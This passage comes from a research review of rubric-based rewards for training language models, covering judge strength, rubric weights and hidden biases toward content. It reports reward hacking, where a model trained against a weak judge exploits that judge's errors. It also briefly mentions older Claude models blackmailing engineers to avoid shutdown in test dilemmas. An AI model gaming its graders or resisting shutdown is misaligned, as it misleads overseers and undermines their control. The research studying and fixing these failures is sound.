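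It made little difference whether people or a model wrote the rubric. The scores differed by 1.1 points, less than the gap between two apparently similar runs in the same paper, which scored 35.9% and 37.2%. Which model wrote the rubric mattered somewhat more. Without reference answers, rubrics from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, and rubrics from GPT-4o led to 34.2%.

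The weights had no clear effect. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional gave a score of 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric, and removing the criteria about pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Weights can change which of two answers scores higher, but they will usually not do so if answers that meet the essential criteria also tend to meet the others. A judge may also identify the important criteria without labels.

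The paper also varied the judge. Across judges of different sizes, final scores ranged from 22.0% to 25.4% without a rubric and from 25.0% to 27.9% with one. Adding a rubric raised the final score with every judge, by 4.7 points with the smallest, Qwen-7B-Instruct. In this experiment, the rubric mattered about as much as the choice of judge. In the main results, GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so a model could have gained by learning what that judge overrates.

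### Criteria that the judge checks badly

A judge's occasional mistakes add noise to a one-off evaluation, but in training the model can learn to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of rubrics with two different judges, GPT-4o-mini (weak) and GPT-OSS-120B (strong). Three frontier models from different companies, which took no part in the training, then checked the verdicts against the same rubrics.

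The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the last check, 25 steps earlier. They calculated how much of this new credit all three frontier models rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three models reject the credit and 0 otherwise. If the model in training gains 10 points of credit and all three models reject 4 of those points, the rate is 40%.

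With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical requests and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Both judges used the same rubrics, so the difference comes from how they applied them.

The rate can rise even if the model learns no new tricks, because an error-prone judge may credit a criterion at one check, drop it at the next and credit it again later, which counts as new credit each time. As real improvement slows, these false credits make up more of the total. But the weak judge's rewards also kept rising while the frontier models' scores levelled off, which random errors alone would not explain. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

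Most of the false credits occurred because judges passed a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted the right topic in place of the right statement. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria that have several parts might therefore help with any judge.

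Self-rewarding training may be more exposed to this problem, because the judge is only as capable as the model being trained. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested possible judges, 37.1% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's verdicts on medical criteria were passes that the frontier models rejected, compared with 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in the main experiment.

One remedy is to give the judge less to decide. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions about images. When a criterion had a definite answer, such as a time or a position, a language model only extracted the value from the response, and a program compared it with the correct one. The language model was not given the correct value, so it could not copy it. A judge still assessed criteria that needed interpretation.

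Yu and colleagues also changed how scores on individual criteria combine into a reward. If an answer fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, its whole reward is zero, however many optional points it earns. This prevents a polished but wrong answer from outscoring a plain correct one, which was possible under the weights in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Across three sets of training data, the method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer. These gains come from the whole method, of which the zero rule is only one part.

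### Qualities missing from the rubric

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model trained by the strong judge, asking the three frontier models to compare its answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

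On scales from 1 to 7, the judges without rubrics rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics help to explain this pattern, because criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

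Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could go wrong, so even rubrics written by people may lean toward things to include. HealthBench's doctor-written rubrics gave 76.1% of their weight to things an answer should contain. The imbalance is a plausible cause of the decline, but Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational. They did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

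The judges without rubrics also favor some kinds of answers over others, and no people were asked to make the same comparison. The trained model's HealthBench score rose throughout, so it improved by the doctors' criteria, but those criteria also mostly reward content and may miss the same faults. The safest reading is that the text strongly affected what the model learned, but not in the way the text's designers wanted.

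### Designer text in the judge's weights

In these experiments the model in training never read the rubrics. It saw only requests, and the rubrics reached it through the rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to measure how much got through. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric in view:

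gap = average of [ log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it ]

The log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when given the rubric. In all four main training runs, the gap correlated closely with the frontier models' scores, at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing at about the time those scores peaked.

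A rubric can therefore influence a model that was never given it. If that model later serves as a judge, some preferences that seem to be its own may come from the rubric. This is an inference, because the researchers measured how the model wrote answers, not how it judged them.

Developers also train models on such text directly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional ethical dilemmas, where they sometimes did things like blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

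What a model learns from one kind of case can fail to carry over to other kinds. A model could learn to follow a constitution in conversation and still apply a different standard when it grades answers.

The effects of the text and the judge are harder to separate when the judge has trained on designer-written text. Kundu and colleagues' judge had learned only to predict text, so its idea of what is good for humanity came mostly from what people had written. If a model that has also trained on its developer's constitution applies the same principle, part of its verdict may come from that document. An experiment that changes only the current prompt would attribute this part to the judge, although a designer wrote the constitution. Comparing the same model's verdicts before and after it trains on a constitution, with the same vague judging prompt, would show how large that part is.
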